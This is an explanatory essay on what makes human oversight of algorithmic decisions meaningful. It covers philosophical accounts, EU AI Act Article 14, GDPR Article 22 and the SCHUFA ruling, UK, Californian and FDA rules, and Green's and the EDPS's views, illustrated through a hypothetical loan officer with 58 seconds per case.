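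It is not yet clear whether the Minab strike will follow this pattern. Former officials who blame people rather than AI are defending the software's reputation much as Elish describes, but they may also be right about the cause.

These cases probably make moral crumple zones look rarer than they are, because long inquiries are good at finding causes beyond the operator. *Machine Failing* (2024) gives the example of the USS John McCain, a US Navy destroyer that collided with a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but investigators later found problems with the ship's navigation software. If the accident had been less serious, investigators might not have looked further, and the crew would have kept the blame.

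## Legal and philosophical standards for meaningful control

Cigna's doctors had the formal authority to reject any denial they signed, including those in batches that reportedly took ten seconds, but this gave them little control. Philosophers and lawmakers have tried to define what more a person in that position needs. A good test of their answers is a hypothetical loan officer who must review 500 applications a day. Software recommends whether to approve each one, and she has 58 seconds to decide.

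### Control over the whole system

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing, and applies them to people and machines together. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed this account for autonomous weapons but intended it to apply more widely. They wanted to prevent responsibility gaps, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes as situations in which no moral agent is responsible.

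Tracking means the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter for those reasons. This can be tested by asking what the system would do if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It gave good results, but it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

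Suppose a loan applicant's income fell while she was on parental leave. The bank's policy is to disregard such a fall if the applicant has returned to work, and a letter in her file confirms that she has. If the software ignores letters and the officer has no time to open the file, the decision will be the same with or without the letter. The decision therefore doesn't track the bank's reasons, even if it happens to be right. But the bank could also meet the tracking condition without the officer, by using software that reads such letters reliably.

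Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also understand that others may justifiably hold her responsible for those effects. She does not have to be in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink before driving.

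Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. The software's developers may know that it doesn't process letters but assume that loan officers will read them. The officers may know that they are responsible for the decisions but assume that the software has processed the letters. Nobody then has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires.

The person who meets the condition could be the head of lending rather than the officer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers should make this check possible. An officer who accepts the quota knowing she can't review the files may bear some responsibility. If her managers hid the software's limits from her, more of the responsibility traces back to them.

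A bank could also change the officer's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists might stay under meaningful control if it had its own lane. Similarly, the bank could send every application that includes a letter to an officer who has ten minutes to read it.

Meaningful control does not guarantee good decisions. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has control over it in this sense, and is to blame for the result. If the reporting on Cigna is accurate, executives there may likewise have had meaningful control over the denials, because the system did what they wanted. The account helps identify who is responsible, but people still have to decide whose reasons the system should serve.

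### What a single reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that the person overseeing a system is effective only if she meets four conditions.

| Condition | Meaning | The loan officer with 58 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a real difference to the outcome | She can override the software, but if each override requires a five-minute report, it uses up the time for five other applications |
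| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the case, the system and her options | She can read the recommendation and perhaps a summary, but not check the documents |
| Self-control | She can choose a course of action and follow it through, which includes staying attentive | She is unlikely to stay attentive through 500 similar cases |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce risk, while giving other interests suitable weight | She may care about the applicants, but her quota rewards speed |

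Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for reducing the risk. If so, a bank can't make its loan officer morally responsible for an error just by having her sign the decision, because she must also have had a fair chance to discover the error. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal responsibility may follow different rules.

Intentions can be a problem even for conscientious staff. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the software's ranking. Her two duties conflict if fairness means inviting someone who looks less suitable on paper. Most reviewers in decision support have a similar double role. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that a more satisfying job could encourage suitable intentions, though designers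 can't prevent someone with bad intentions from doing the job badly.

Sterz and colleagues leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because this depends on the task. A person may need only a few seconds to confirm that a photograph shows someone driving, but much longer to judge whether the driver is breaking the law. The conditions are therefore hard to use as a pass-or-fail test. The physicians in the heart-sound study had a quiet room, the original recordings and the power to disagree, and an inspector might well have concluded before the experiment that they knew enough. Yet they did little better than chance at catching the software's errors.

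Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they take into account the risks that human intervention adds. An organisation can check Sterz's conditions before it introduces a system, but it has to measure the results to find out whether meeting them was enough.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The European Commission estimated that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*).

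Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must assign the work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, under Article 26. As appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable those people to do five things:

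- **Understand and monitor the system.** The loan officer should know what the software does badly, and someone must be able to spot anomalies and malfunctions. She could hardly do this from individual applications, so the bank would need to give her figures on many cases or assign the monitoring to another team.
- **Remain aware of automation bias.** She should know that people tend to rely too much on a system's output.
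- **Interpret the output correctly.** She should know whether a score of 70 means a 70 percent chance of repayment or something else. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 does not mention understanding the system's *input*, which may matter just as much. If the software has mistaken a monthly income for an annual one, she could interpret the score perfectly and still reach the wrong decision.
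- **Disregard, override or reverse the output.** This includes deciding not to use the system at all in a particular situation.
- **Stop the system.** A stop button or similar procedure must bring it to a halt in a safe state. A bank might reserve this power for a supervisor, but then loan officers need a quick way to reach her.

Laux and Ruschemeier believe the Act's duty on automation bias is the first EU legal provision to name a cognitive bias, and they found little in the legislative history to explain why lawmakers chose this one. They note that the Act leaves out algorithm aversion, which can also cause errors.

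Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since the physicians in Qazi's 2025 trial had learned to evaluate AI output critically and wrong advice still lowered their scores. Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the duty to enable awareness falls on the wrong company, or at least on only one of the right ones. The provider bears the duty, but the bias occurs at the deployer, where managers set quotas and decide how much time staff get. A software company could display an excellent warning, and the bank could still give its officer 58 seconds per case. The Act's requirement that deployers provide support might cover this problem, but it doesn't set a minimum time per case.

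Regulators may also struggle to prove a breach. To show that a reviewer relied too much on the software, they need to know what the right decision was, and often nobody does. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) concludes that traditional compliance tests cannot easily check whether oversight is effective. European standards bodies are writing technical standards, but Sterz and colleagues note that these create only a presumption of compliance, so courts may have to decide what "effective" means. In her opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* (2026), McClune complains that nobody says who the overseer is or exactly how to comply. The first complaint is overstated, because Article 26 sets out what qualities deployers should look for in an overseer, but she has a point about how to comply.

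### Two people for a biometric match

The European Commission's *Article 14* has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a wanted person's face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

The second check helps little if both people make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are independent and each wrongly confirms 20 percent of false matches, both will confirm only 4 percent. The rule also causes more true matches to be missed. If each person confirms 90 percent of true matches, again independently, both will confirm only 81 percent.

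The wording quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person rule where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. A false match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a refused entry, so the protection may be missing where people need it most.

### When the high-risk duties apply

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the AI Omnibus postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. The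 loan officer's bank therefore has until December 2027. No court has yet had to decide whether 58 seconds is enough under Article 14.

### When a score is itself the decision

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies to the bank. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

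Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities said that a company can't avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, such as by adding a person just to approve every decision. They said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, which the loan officer in our example doesn't have time to do.

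The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her an unfavourable score. She asked how the score was calculated, but SCHUFA would not reveal the factors and their weights, calling them a trade secret. SCHUFA also argued that it had only produced a score and that the bank had made the decision.

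The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a company such as a bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, there could be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

The Court based its ruling on the score's influence rather than the person's formal position. If our bank buys its scores from an agency and its officers reject almost everyone below a certain score, Article 22 may apply to the agency even though an officer signs each rejection. The Court did not say how often decisions must match the score to count as "drawing strongly" on it. Judges would learn more than they would from that rate by checking how often officers changed the outcome when the file contained a good reason to do so.

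### British and Californian definitions

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A significant decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful involvement. The Act also allows companies to automate more decisions than before, provided they offer safeguards such as human intervention and a way to contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, remain more restricted.

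California's privacy agency has adopted a more precise definition. Its rules on automated decision-making, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover significant decisions about matters such as employment, housing and health care. They apply if technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To show that a person was truly involved, a business needs someone who:

- knows how to interpret and use the technology's output,
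- reviews and analyses that output along with any other relevant information, and
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A recruiter in California with 58 seconds per applicant might know how to interpret a score and have the authority to ignore it, but she would probably not meet the analysis requirement unless the applications were very short. If she didn't, her employer would have to tell applicants about the technology and, in many cases, let them opt out of it.

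California's test depends on what the reviewer does, while the test in the SCHUFA ruling depends on how much the score influences the outcome. The two can give different results, because a recruiter could analyse every application properly and still agree with nearly every recommendation if the software was good. Neither test directly assesses whether human involvement made the decisions better.

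### US rules for clinical software

In the United States, a doctor's ability to check a recommendation can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software that made it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, the software must, among other things, let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. The exclusion does not cover programs that analyse medical images or signals, so it would not cover the heart-sound system.

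FDA guidance from 2022 excluded software for time-critical decisions from the exemption to the device rules, partly because of automation bias. In January 2026, the agency relaxed other parts of the guidance. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software otherwise qualifies for the exemption.

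This approach relies heavily on the doctor because her review partly replaces the regulator's own, whereas in most other settings it adds to other checks. The legal requirement is also only that the software enable her to check its advice, and she may not do so. In the experiment with 46 physicians described earlier, participants followed a language model's advice more often when it gave a citation, including when the advice was wrong. A link to the evidence can therefore satisfy a requirement that doctors be able to check the advice while making them less likely to question it.

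### Green's case against relying on human oversight

All these rules assume that a suitable person with enough time and authority can oversee an algorithm. Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that the evidence does not support this assumption. He surveyed 41 policies from around the world and concluded that people are largely unable to do what the policies expect of them.

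Green thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm as well as fail to help. An agency that wants to use a flawed tool can point to the official who approves each case, which gives the tool a legitimacy it would not have on its own merits. The public feels safer than it should, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can shift responsibility to the official.

He proposes making institutions responsible instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could adopt the tool only after democratic approval.

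The Dutch benefits affair shows why deciding whether to use a tool should come first. Under Green's procedure, a ministry would have had to defend scoring parents by nationality before any official opened a file. Careful review of the files could not have made that risk factor acceptable. But the procedure would not have prevented all the harm, much of which came from a harsh repayment rule that the tax authority could have applied without software.

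Green's claim about human ability is harder to accept as a generalization. Child-protection workers in Allegheny County corrected many faulty scores, and those in Colorado seem to have made better decisions with a score than without one. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is mixed but warn against dismissing oversight before defining what would make it effective. Green's demand for evidence is still reasonable, because results vary so much between settings that an agency can't assume its own staff will resemble the more successful ones.

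Evidence from a laboratory may not carry over to an office, and an agency can't collect evidence from real use before it uses the tool. A trial on past cases, followed by a small randomised pilot, would be a reasonable compromise. Green's proposal concerns governments. A private bank has no obvious equivalent of democratic approval, though a regulator could require it to publish its evidence.

### The European Data Protection Supervisor's answer

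The EDPS cites Green in its 2025 paper on human oversight and concedes much of his argument. It rejects the use of human reviewers as a safety net for defective algorithms, and it warns that confidence in them can lead organisations to neglect testing. But it concludes that oversight can work under the right conditions. It adopts Sterz's four conditions and puts much of the burden of meeting them on the organisation:

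- Reviewers need enough time for the particular judgement they have to make, as well as stable and humane working conditions.
- They must be able to override the system without fear of punishment. The EDPS gives the example of the UK's 2020 school exam algorithm, which gave about 40 percent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An outside advisory group existed but had no power to change how the algorithm was used.
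- Their training should include examples of the system's failures and explain which kind of error does more harm.
- Outside auditors should examine how people use the system as well as how well the software performs. One such audit found that Spanish police followed a domestic-violence risk tool in 95 percent of cases, which raised doubts about how independent their judgement was.

When staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the system is making the decisions and to add safeguards accordingly. Under that presumption, our loan officer's bank could not use her signature as proof that a person had made the decision.

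The EDPS also discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to build distrust into institutions. Organisations would have to justify using a system, rotate the people who supervise it, let those affected go to court, and publish tests of whether human oversight works. This brings the EDPS close to Green's position. The main difference is that Green wants the public to approve a tool before an agency adopts it. The EDPS paper is not binding, and it says that it does not interpret the law.

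The European Data Protection Supervisor suggests that staff check a sample of decisions when there are too many to review them all. This can reveal a general fault, but a person whose case is not in the sample may suffer an error that nobody notices.

### The person on the other side of the decision

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises research on human oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses the AI. The person subject to the decision may be the only one who knows that it is wrong, and Ji thinks the central question is whether that person can understand, question and influence it.

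Suppose the bank rejects the applicant who was on parental leave. To contest the decision, she first has to know that software was involved and why it counted against her. If the bank relied on the contract or consent exceptions, the GDPR gives her the right to have a person intervene, to express her view and to contest the decision. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in many high-risk decisions. In a 2025 case about a customer who was refused a 10-euro-a-month phone contract in Austria, the EU Court of Justice held that an explanation must be intelligible and that handing over a formula is not enough.

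An explanation is most useful if the applicant can act on it. Researchers use the term recourse for a person's ability to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. A loan applicant can act on being told that she would have got the loan with proof that she is back at work, but not on being told that she would have got it if she were ten years younger. Ji notes that later research added a requirement that the suggested change be achievable in practice.

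Recourse has limits when the rule itself is unjust. Ji objects that recourse usually begins after an institution has fixed the goal and the criteria. The Dutch parents who really had made a small mistake needed to challenge the repayment rule, because correcting the facts would not have helped them.

Contesting a decision also takes time, confidence and sometimes money. Cigna expected few patients to appeal. People who most need a benefit or a loan may be the least able to fight for it, so an organisation that relies on complaints to find its errors will miss many of them. A successful appeal also cannot undo some harms, such as the 83 days the man in Kentucky spent in jail.

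The person who hears a complaint needs the same things as the original reviewer. If the bank sends the applicant's letter to another officer who has 58 seconds and sees the same score, the applicant has a right to human intervention but little chance of changing the result. A better process would give that officer time to read the letter and the authority to approve the loan, and might withhold the score until the officer had formed a view.

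The bank should also record why complaints succeed, or it may correct individual cases without fixing the underlying fault, as happened under Robodebt. Ten successful complaints about unread letters would suggest that the software has a fault and that the bank should reopen the cases of people who never complained.
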